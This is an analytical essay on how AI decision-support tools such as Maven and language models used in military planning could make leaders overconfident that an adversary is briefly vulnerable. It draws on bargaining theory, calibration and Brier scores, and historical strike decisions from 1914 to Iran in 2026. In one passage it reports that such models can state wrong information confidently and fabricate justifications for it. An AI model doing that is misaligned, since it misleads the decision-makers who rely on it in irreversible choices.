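# How AI decision-support tools can make leaders overconfident that an adversary is briefly vulnerable

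## What a window of opportunity is, and how confidence in one leads to a strike

In the study of war, a window of opportunity is a limited period in which a state believes it can attack or coerce a rival on better terms than it will have later. For example, the rival's army may be halfway through a reorganisation, or its air defences may be short of missiles that a factory will deliver by spring. Because the state expects its advantage to end, it has a reason to act quickly that it would not have if it expected the rival to stay weak.

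Leaders have to infer such a window from partial and sometimes planted evidence. Governments now make some of these inferences with decision-support systems, which are software that analyses information, forecasts or recommends options while a person makes the decision. A good forecast can stop a leader from acting on a hunch, but a bad one can make the hunch seem based on measurement. The leader is then overconfident, which means stating more certainty than their record of being right supports, when making a decision that nobody can reverse.

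### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preventive strike is an attack meant to avoid fighting later on worse terms, when no enemy attack is imminent. A state launches a preemptive strike because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Leaders who think an attack is hours or days away look for concrete signs, such as fuelled missiles or troops moving to the border. Leaders who strike preventively act on a forecast of the balance of power months or years ahead, and most window assessments are forecasts of this kind. Governments have a motive to describe preventive strikes as preemptive, because self-defence against an imminent attack is much easier to justify in law.

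Preventive motives seem to be more common than preemptive ones. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Pure preemption is harder to find. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but Fearon finds none who reasoned that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed.

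### Why a coming shift in power can make war tempting

Because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, there is in principle always a settlement that gives each side more than it could expect from fighting. Fearon asks why rational leaders fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

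Suppose a rival is weak this year and will be strong next year. To avoid an attack now, it has to offer terms at least as good as its opponent could win by fighting. It can make large concessions today, but most of what is at stake lies in later years, and for those it can offer only a promise. Once it recovers, it will be able to demand better terms, and it will do so even if its leaders sincerely promised restraint. The opponent expects this, so it attacks if fighting now is worth more than today's concessions plus the worse terms that would follow. Both governments would have preferred the promised deal if someone could have guaranteed it.

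This argument doesn't depend on a misunderstanding or on either side being bent on conquest. Both sides agree about who is stronger and when. Fearon argues that a state that expects to lose ground attacks because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, rather than a later attack, as is commonly assumed. German leaders in 1914, for example, worried that a stronger Russia would be free to press its claims in the Balkans, whether or not it ever attacked Germany.

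The shift in power has to be both large and fast. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition simple enough to work by hand. Let *d* be the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning if the war comes later instead of now. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, attacking now pays when

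Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, attacking makes sense only if the rival's chance of winning will otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy a tenth, a rise of about 11 points is enough. When the rise is smaller than the threshold, the two sides can reach a bargain that holds. Powell also shows that the same mechanism explains preemption, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift of power. The same condition applies, but Δ is now the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if the enemy does.

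In these models everyone knows Δ and *d*, but in a real crisis leaders have to estimate them, and a misleading tool can distort those estimates. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If the true shift is 15 points, bargaining can work, but if a forecast puts it at 30, war becomes the better choice under the same theory. Leaders may not correct the error as the crisis unfolds. Fearon remarks that he knows of no clear instance in any international crisis of leaders lowering their own odds of victory because the other side refused to back down, even though they often revise their view of its willingness to fight.

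Even a real window does not necessarily lead to war. Fearon cites Jack Levy, another scholar of the causes of war, who holds that preventive motives are rarely enough to start one by themselves. Fearon himself thinks that in 1914 these motives made Berlin more willing to run a risk that had other sources. The recovering side can also avoid war by giving up or limiting some of its new strength, much as states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes allowed their neighbours compensating gains.

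### The four claims inside a window assessment

A window assessment is a judgement that an adversary is vulnerable now, that the vulnerability will close, and that acting on it would succeed. "Succeed" covers two separate matters, since an attack can achieve its military aim and still bring a retaliation that the attacker cannot live with. That leaves four claims:

1. The rival is weak now.
2. The weakness will close.
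3. An attack would succeed.
4. The response would be bearable.

The four claims call for different kinds of knowledge. Satellite images and intercepted messages are fairly direct evidence of present weakness. Whether the window will close depends on factories, budgets and politics. Predicting whether an attack would succeed is a task for combat models, and the rival's response depends on choices its leaders have not yet made. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of military decision-support systems, distinguishes predictions based on well-understood physical laws, such as the path of a ballistic missile, from predictions about human decisions. Even the weather, which follows known physics and has long been measured densely, can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead. The review also cites research showing that almost no combat models other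 than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. Claims 3 and 4 are therefore usually less well supported than claim 1, and a briefing that states all four with the same confidence hides the difference.

All four claims also have to be true. If each has an 85% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. A leader who hears "85%" four times may think the case is strong, when it is little better than a coin toss. For the combined chance to reach 80%, each claim would need a nearly 95% chance of being right.

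Treating the claims as independent is a simplification. If four claims are each 85% likely, the chance that all are true can be anywhere from 40%, if no two can be false together, to 85%, if they are always all true or all false. Some dependence is reasonable here, because a rival that really is weak is easier to beat. But claims can also be dependent because they share sources, in which case one successful deception can make all four wrong. It is safer to estimate how likely each claim is *given that the earlier ones are true*, and multiply those estimates.

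### When striking looks better than waiting

Let S be the value a leader puts on a successful strike, F the value of a failed one and W the value of waiting. If *p* is the probability of success, a strike is worth *p*S + (1 − *p*)F on average. That beats waiting when

*p* > (W − F)/(S − F).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Take S = 10, F = −90 and W = −10: success brings a modest gain, failure is a disaster, and waiting means living with a somewhat stronger rival. The threshold is then 80/100, or 80%. (The numbers are only illustrative, and the rule assumes a leader who weighs outcomes by their averages. A more cautious leader would want better odds.)

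Suppose the true chance of success is 60%. The strike is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−90) = −30, against −10 for waiting, so the leader should wait. If the leader's advisers put the chance at 85%, the strike appears to be worth −5, and the leader correctly follows the rule and orders it. The advisers' error leaves the leader 20 units worse off on average than waiting would.

An ordinary mistake can lead a leader to believe that a strike has an 85% chance of success. If a strike succeeds only when the rival is weak, the attack works and the response is bearable, and each of these conditions independently has an 85% chance of being met, the strike has about a 61% chance of success. The leader may still hear 85% if someone passing on the analysts' estimates reports the figure for each condition as the figure for the whole plan.

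The remaining claim, that the weakness will end, affects W, the value of the peace the state will have to accept once the rival has recovered. W is how the commitment problem enters the calculation. If advisers exaggerate how fast the window is closing, waiting looks worse than it is. If they put W at −30 instead of −10, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. The true chance of success, 60%, then equals the threshold, and overestimating it by one point is enough to favor a strike. Exaggerated urgency does the same harm as exaggerated odds, and it is harder to spot because no one has misreported the chance of success.

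The two errors also add up. In every row below, the true chance of success is 60% and the true value of waiting is −10.

| What the leader hears | Chance of success | Value of waiting | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 60% | −10 | 80% | Wait |
| Odds far too high | 85% | −10 | 80% | Strike |
| Urgency far too high, odds one point too high | 61% | −30 | 60% | Strike |
| Both somewhat too high | 72% | −20 | 70% | Strike |

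The last row is probably the most realistic. With either exaggeration alone, the leader would have waited, because 72% is below 80% and 60% is below 70%. A reviewer who checked the two figures separately might approve both.

Underestimating the harm from a failed strike has a similar effect. If the leader values failure at −40 instead of −90, the threshold drops to 60% again. W should also usually be higher than leaders assume, because waiting gives them time to collect evidence, negotiate, or strike later if the case improves. Telling a leader that the window is about to close amounts to saying that this extra time is worthless, and leaders who believe it will act on poor odds. Fearon recounts that when Japan's imperial council chose war with Russia in February 1904, the chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning, and only if it attacked at once. With the S and F used here, even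 odds justify a strike only when waiting is worth less than −40.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Because the rule depends on a probability, the people and programs that supply probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If they are calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability come true. A forecaster whose 90% claims come true only 60% of the time is overconfident, and a leader who takes those claims at face value will treat an 80% threshold as met when the evidence supports only about 60%.

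The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a system makes ten forecasts at 90% and six come true. Each of the six hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the four misses adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the score, which is the average, is 0.33. If the system had given 60% to the same ten events, each hit would have added 0.16 and each miss 0.36, for a score of 0.24. Answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the events, would have scored 0.25, which is better than the confident system's 0.33.

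The difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is 0.09, which is the square of the gap between the stated 90% and the actual 60%. That part comes from overconfidence, and stating the odds as 60% would remove it. The remaining 0.24 comes from the system's inability to tell which six events would happen. Better knowledge might reduce it, though some of it may be impossible for anyone to remove. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Enough tosses will firmly establish that heads comes up half the time, but they won't help predict the next toss. They put predicting where an enemy will move in the same class.

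Good calibration is not sufficient either. A forecaster can easily achieve it by giving every case the base rate, which is how often something happens in general, without considering evidence about the particular case. A leader cannot use these forecasts to judge whether this month differs from any other.

Window assessments are also hard to score. Nobody finds out whether a strike would have worked if the leader waits, and an attack produces only one result. Collecting ten comparable results might take a century. Any record of calibration has to come from related questions that do get answered, such as whether the rival will repair a radar site by March. A good record on those questions is only indirect evidence of how well the same source can judge whether a strike would work.

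A poorly calibrated forecast does damage only if people act on it, and people are known to act too readily on forecasts from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a set of articles on AI and the decision to fight, think that language models make this bias worse, because their fluent prose imitates deliberation and users who mistake it for actual deliberation will defer more readily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, so users who check an answer by asking for reasons may only become more convinced of the error.

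### What armed forces use in 2026

The most widespread system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. The number of American users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Between those months, the United States carried out Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. Stanley also conceded that the department had underestimated how long past wars would last. Such underestimates are errors in the third and fourth claims of a window assessment, and fast targeting does not correct them.

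NATO has its own version of Maven. It reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security board has cleared it for the classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run models from several developers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that more than 10,000 people use the platform and that it combines data from NATO's targeting system, intelligence services and operations centres. Individual members are also buying Maven. Poland has signed a contract, Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

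Much of this has little to do with starting wars. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and the public argument about it concerns targeting. Craig Jones, who studies the role of lawyers in war, worries in a Fortune piece (2026) that software now recommends targets faster in some ways than people can think. That problem is serious, but it arises once a government has decided to fight. Erskine and Miller complain that the decision whether to fight at all gets far less attention.

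Some tools are closer to it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. The Soufan Center (2026), drawing on the same newspaper, places that use in the lead-up to the strikes. The timing matters because a simulation run before the strikes is evidence about *p*, while one run a week later helps commanders fight a war that has already started.

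Thunderforge is another example. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit commissioned it from a group of companies led by Scale AI. According to Defense One (2025), the plan was to combine language models, AI-driven simulations and wargames in which software agents play the sides. The American commands for the Pacific and Europe were to be the first users, and its tasks were to be campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Pacific command prepared to try it that summer against a simulated enemy in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Both commands were reportedly using it by October 2026, but the source, *Media Monitor* (2026), is a news digest that passes on Scale AI's own promotional material. NATO staff also used Maven to automate the opposing force's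 responses in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. Software that plays the enemy supplies claim 4, a view of how the enemy would respond.

Vendors advertise this kind of use. Erskine and Miller quote Scale AI's pitch for Defense Llama, a language model for military planners, which lists "understanding adversary vulnerabilities" among its purposes. They also cite reported trials in which the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors for American special forces used machine learning to anticipate enemy attacks. Probasco and colleagues list tasks that officials and companies had proposed for such systems, including early warning of preparations for war and estimating the probability that a course of action would succeed. Early warning is mainly relevant to preemption, while the probability of success is the number required by the strike-or-wait rule.

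It is uncertain how far this has already gone. Erskine and Miller say AI now contributes to decisions on war indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis, and they expect a more direct contribution that is "imminent and inevitable". Indirect influence is enough to cause trouble, because a prime minister who has never seen the software still weighs estimates of the chance of success and the risks of waiting that it may have helped shape. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that earlier military technologies changed the means available to commanders, while AI also affects how they generate and evaluate their options.

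Such tools can also improve leaders' judgment. In the worked example, a system that gave a well-calibrated estimate of 60% to a leader whose instinct was 85% would have prevented a bad strike. Problems arise when buyers expect the tools to remove uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement claiming that AI can change how people perceive the costs and benefits of a conflict while "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". If leaders perceive those costs and benefits differently, the level of confidence they require before striking will change, whether or not their perceptions are accurate.

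### From data to adversary

An estimate passes through several stages before it leads to a strike. Sensors and informants cover some of the adversary's forces and miss others, and CSET warns that sensor placement and deliberate deception can both skew the data. A model turns the data into a forecast, with few past wars to learn from. An adviser cuts the forecast down to a page and decides which caveats to keep. The leader weighs the result against S, F and W, which no dataset can settle, and perhaps against a preference formed long before. Adding about six points of confidence at each of these four stages would raise a 60% chance to nearly 85%, even if nobody made a mistake large enough to notice. The adversary has also influenced what the sensors could detect from the start. Its leaders will decide how severe the response is, and they may have their own software forecasting that their window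 is about to close.

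## What past decisions to strike first show about judging an adversary's weakness

Scholars disagree about how often windows of opportunity lead to war. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) argues that they are a major cause and that governments habitually exaggerate them. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) concludes that states seldom act on them. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) finds only three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Fearon's reading of July 1914 would remove the First World War from that list. Reiter's count excludes preventive wars, which are what most window assessments lead to. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) takes a middle position on preventive wars. It argues that the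 motive gets stronger as leaders expect a steeper decline, think a later war more likely and feel surer of winning now, but that other causes usually operate alongside it.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A.J.P. Taylor looked at the great powers' wars and checked whether a window preceded them, while Lebow asks whether windows lead to war, so both can be right. Suppose leaders started 20 of 80 major wars because they saw a window, and saw 400 windows in all over the same period. A quarter of the wars would then have come from windows, but only one window in twenty would have led to war. The figure of a quarter is realistic, since published counts put preventive and preemptive wars together at between a fifth and a third of major interstate wars since Napoleon. The 400 is invented, because nobody has a good count of the times leaders saw a window and let it pass.

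A government deciding whether to strike needs to know how often attacks made during a supposed window of vulnerability went as the attackers expected. The cases below are too few to show this, and some are famous because they went badly. They are more useful for showing which part of the judgement failed.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. He said Germany could still cope with its enemies but might not be able to once Russia had rearmed, so the government should bring on a war soon. The evidence for Russia's military growth was solid. The Russian parliament was funding a much larger army, due by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry it west faster.

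Moltke was much less sure of winning than this advice suggests. Years earlier he had warned the Kaiser that the next war would be long and exhausting, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called the decision a leap in the dark. They went ahead because they thought waiting would be worse. Russian troops entered East Prussia within weeks, sooner than German planners had expected, France survived the opening offensive, and Britain joined the war. Germany had passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had left Russia far weaker than it was in 1914. At that time, German leaders did not yet expect Russia to outgrow them so soon.

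Japan's leaders in 1941 had even less reason to expect victory. The United States had cut off their oil, and the navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Their window for attack was closing because Japan itself was growing weaker. The fleet could still fight well, but each month of waiting would use up fuel while American shipyards built more warships.

The clearest warning came from the Total War Research Institute, which the Japanese government had founded in October 1940. The institute produced studies and had no advisory role, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a history of Japan's war planning. In the summer of 1941 its trainees, mostly young officials and officers, acted as the cabinet of a "Blue Country" and made its decisions month by month. The secret *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War* show that in the August round they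 chose to stall a conciliatory proposal and to promise a treaty partner that they would not attack it while it kept the treaty.

By late August the Institute had concluded that Japan would lose any war with the United States. The War Ministry and the army's intelligence staff had reached similar estimates, according to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog history of the period. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, reportedly dismissed the Institute's conclusion as a desk exercise and pointed out that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without expecting to.

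The navy also had doubts. Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026) describes a staff conference at which Admiral Fukudome said that Japan would have no merchant shipping capacity left if the war ran into a third year. Admiral Yamamoto, who had designed the Pearl Harbor attack, thought that a war with America had little chance of success and that Japan should not fight it, and Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, passed on this view. Most cabinet-level military leaders left evidence of similar doubts but did not voice them in council.

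The same leaders were rightly confident about the opening campaign. In late October they judged that the first operations in the south would be hard but would succeed, and within about six months Japan had overrun South-East Asia. They had sound forecasts for both the first months and the years after. But to expect early success to lead to a tolerable peace, they had to assume that the United States would tire of the war and settle, and it did not. In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, the historian Moriyama objects to the popular image of the Japanese as "information illiterate". The Institute's forecast supports that objection, because the information existed and senior officials heard it.

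Both governments chose to strike largely because they placed a low value on waiting. The strike-or-wait threshold implies that leaders who think peace will ruin them will accept poor odds of success, so a correct forecast of those odds may not stop them.

### Israel in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's generals told the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that the Egyptian army was unready and that each day of delay gave it more time to dig in. Eshkol resisted their pressure for about two weeks, partly to make sure the United States would not object.

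Israel's delay in going to war in 1967 left time for an outside check on the military balance. Israel had given the Americans an alarming estimate of Arab strength, but CIA analysts rejected it and told President Johnson that Israel could beat any combination of its neighbours, probably within a week or two. Israel attacked on 5 June, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground that morning, and won the war in six days.

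This judgement had several advantages. It covered a short campaign and rested on things analysts could count, such as aircraft, runways and the minutes between sorties. Israeli pilots had rehearsed the attack for years. Analysts in a second government, which would have preferred no war, independently reached the same answer.

Israeli leaders judged the aftermath less well. Many expected to trade the captured land for peace, but the Arab governments refused to negotiate in September 1967, and Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973. The easy victory may have made the 1973 surprise worse, since Israeli intelligence had come to believe that Egypt was too weak to attack. Reiter classes the 1967 war as preemptive, but this is debatable. Menachem Begin, who was a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's deployments had not proved an attack was coming and that Israel had chosen to strike.

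### Iraq in 1980 and Russia in 2022

Iran looked like an easy target in 1980. Its revolution had purged the officer corps, sanctions had cut off spare parts, and oil exports were falling. In the first half of that year, Iraq's General Military Intelligence Directorate (1980) compiled a top-secret survey of Iran's political parties, opposition groups, economy, and the state of its army units, navy and air force. In July, Iraqi military intelligence concluded that "Iran has no power to launch wide offensive operations against Iraq", or to defend itself on a large scale. The encyclopedia article *Iran–Iraq War*, which quotes the assessment, lists Iraq's forces at the time as 242,000 soldiers, 2,350 tanks and 340 combat aircraft.

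That assessment's wording, "it is clear that", expresses more certainty than Iraq's sources could support. According to the CIA's *Iraqi Human Intelligence Collection*, Iraq began collecting intelligence on revolutionary Iran only around the start of the war, and the effort was small at first. Saddam Hussein invaded in September. Fandom's *Iran–Iraq War* recounts that the offensive had stalled by December and that Iran had retaken nearly all the lost ground by June 1982. The fighting lasted until 1988.

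Iraqi intelligence was largely right that the Iranian army was in disarray before the 1980 invasion. But the invasion gave a divided country a common enemy, brought in large numbers of volunteers, and persuaded the new government to release imprisoned pilots so that they could fly again. A survey completed in June could not have included these changes, because they were responses to the attack.

Russia's leaders made a similar mistake about Ukraine in 2022 and also misjudged the balance of forces. In his speech of 24 February, Vladimir Putin presented the invasion as a response to a closing window of opportunity, saying that a showdown was only a matter of time and that Russia's enemies were waiting for the right moment. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, 2022) concludes that Moscow planned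 for about ten days of fighting, followed by occupation. Russia's security service had reportedly commissioned opinion surveys that showed Ukrainians had little trust in their government, and its officers seem to have taken this as a sign that few would fight.

Nobody outside the Kremlin knows exactly how certain the advice to Putin was before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Three days before the invasion, state television showed members of his security council giving their views one by one. When the head of foreign intelligence suggested giving the West a last chance to negotiate, Putin pressed him until he supported Putin's position. Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks, and Russia was still fighting three years later. American officials also overrated the Russian army, and some expected Kyiv to fall within days. A second opinion had been a useful check in 1967, but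 in 2022 both governments relied on similar counts of Russian equipment and made the same mistake.

### The decision to attack Iran in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case of window reasoning. Both governments called the attack preemptive, but the arguments their leaders made in private were mostly preventive. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which reprints New York Times reporting based on anonymous interviews with people who knew of the discussions.

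On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, briefed President Trump for an hour in the White House Situation Room. His team said that conditions pointed to almost certain victory and that a bombing campaign could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks. They said the Iranian government would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and was unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries. They also predicted that protests would resume and might bring the government down. Netanyahu argued that delay would make any later attack harder, because Iran was speeding up missile production and could soon shield its nuclear programme. Everyone in the room knew that Iran could build missiles much faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors.

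This was a window assessment containing all four claims. Senior aides also made the first claim, telling Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

American analysts worked overnight to check Israel's case for attacking Iran, splitting it into four objectives and judging each separately. They thought US forces could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbours. They considered the other two objectives, a popular uprising and a new secular government, detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the scenarios for regime change "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem" and stayed interested in the first two objectives.

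An assessment of objectives does not cover the enemy's response, and Trump received warnings about that separately and in a weaker form. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the joint chiefs, told him that a long campaign would drain stocks of interceptors and that the Strait of Hormuz would be very hard to secure. Trump assumed that Iran would give in before it closed the strait. Caine was so careful never to recommend for or against the war that some listeners thought he was arguing every side at once. When he said that part of the operation would be difficult, and then that cheap precision bombs were practically unlimited, Trump seemed to hear the second remark as cancelling the first. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, was more direct. Ynet reports that days before the attack she warned Trump that killing Khamenei could bring in a harder-line government, and that Iran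 would probably move to close the strait and strike American forces and allies across the region.

Trump's confidence seems to have come from recent successes. Iran had responded weakly when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had captured Venezuela's president without losing anyone. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew the war would turn out well, Trump answered, "Because it always is". The Irish Times' account includes no numerical probability or AI forecast, although Central Command was reportedly using a language model for assessments in the same period.

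The people setting the deadline for a strike on Iran moved it to suit themselves. On 14 January Netanyahu asked Trump to postpone any strike until Israel had more interceptors, according to Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran*. In late February he urged speed, because new intelligence showed that Khamenei and other senior officials were about to meet above ground in daylight. The opportunity to kill those particular people was real and brief, but it was not evidence of whether Iran would be harder to defeat in a year. Trump's negotiators thought they could probably get some kind of agreement, but only after months of talks.

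At the final meeting, on 26 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that the United States would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now. Gabbard was not invited, nor were the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage any disruption of the oil supply. Trump gave the order the next day. *All the President's men*, by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, reports that he later described the operation as the "last chance" to remove Iran's government.

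The attack killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba replaced him. Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. In late August the Revolutionary Guards still controlled the country, and Ynet put the dead at about 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that on 4 December Iran was still setting conditions for reopening the strait, tankers were still coming under attack, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

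*Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* (O'Neill, 2026) blames the president's decisions rather than the analysts, which seems mostly right. The analysts rejected the prediction of an uprising, and none came. Gabbard predicted both the closure of the strait and the harder-line succession. The exception is the analysts' judgement that American power could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They called this achievable rather than certain, but nine months of war have not achieved it, and it was one of the two objectives on which Trump based his decision.

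### Windows that leaders let pass

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and for years afterwards it had far more than the Soviet Union. Some officials wanted to use that lead while it lasted. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. In 1953 Eisenhower privately wondered whether the country had a duty to fight before the Soviet arsenal grew, but by the end of 1954 his government had formally ruled out preventive war. Historians often attribute this restraint to a moral aversion to starting wars, though fear of a Soviet invasion of western Europe must have counted as well.

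The intelligence behind these debates was poor. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reprints a 1950 estimate that the Soviet Union had 25 usable atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. The analysts also expected Soviet strength relative to the West to peak in about 1952, and they warned that Moscow might start a war around then. The Soviet Union was therefore more vulnerable than American leaders believed. A perfectly accurate system would have shown them that it was almost defenceless against a nuclear attack and unable to answer in kind, and that knowledge might not have made the world safer.

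American leaders faced the same question about China a decade later. As China neared its first nuclear test, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied ways to destroy its nuclear facilities, and in 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, disputed the second claim of the window assessment, that waiting would be dangerous. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because China could not use it without inviting its own destruction. He also argued that an attack might well miss some of the facilities. That September the president's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested a bomb in October, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

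In both cases, the advocates of a strike correctly predicted that the rival would grow stronger, but they were wrong about how bad that would be.

### RYAN, the Soviet computer model

By the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared that the United States might see an opportunity to attack them, and the KGB had a computer model to estimate how large that opportunity was. The fullest public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The KGB's programme is usually called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The Board calls the model VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise".

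In the 1970s, the KGB developed a model for assessing the balance of power and told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that this could no longer be done without it. The model held about 40,000 weighted data elements. About 200 employees fed in new figures, and the state planning agency supplied classified data on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The designers reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

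The model set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board also reports that the Soviet Union would then launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks, but the words introducing this claim are redacted, so readers cannot tell who made it or how reliable the source was. The Board found no evidence that the model was tied to operational plans or that the Politburo ever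 made contingency plans based on its results, and it considered the model's influence on Soviet leaders unclear. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* therefore overstates the threshold's role when it calls it a "semi-automated green-light for nuclear war".

A ratio of this kind can fall without any change in the country it describes. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would have dropped from 45 to 40. And if the inputs were accurate to within a tenth, which would be good for a figure that combines warheads with currency reserves, the true value behind a score of 45 could be anywhere from about 40 to 50. The Board's account mentions no margin of error.

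A more basic problem is that the model measured relative strength but did not estimate whether the United States wanted to attack. KGB analysts assumed that Washington might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, so the score looked like a measure of danger. However carefully the 200 employees updated the data, they could not have discovered that this assumption was false.

The Board suspected that the model was still persuasive. Nearly all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the model gave them a scientific-looking number for a confusing situation. Soviet doctrine added to the danger because it held that the side that launched its nuclear weapons first would have an overwhelming advantage. The fear of a surprise attack also had some basis. American simulations suggested that after such an attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100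 warheads its war plans required.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what the Soviets might fear.

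Historians still disagree about how close the danger was. CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) heads its conclusion "The War Scare Was for Real", and another CIA article holds that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's warnings so that they could attack first. When the National Security Archive (2015) published the Board's review, it acknowledged that others have dismissed the debate as an echo chamber built on poor research. The narrower claim that the Soviet fear was sincere has better support. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 study for the American government that interviewed former Soviet officials and found that US analysts had understated Moscow's fear of a first strike.

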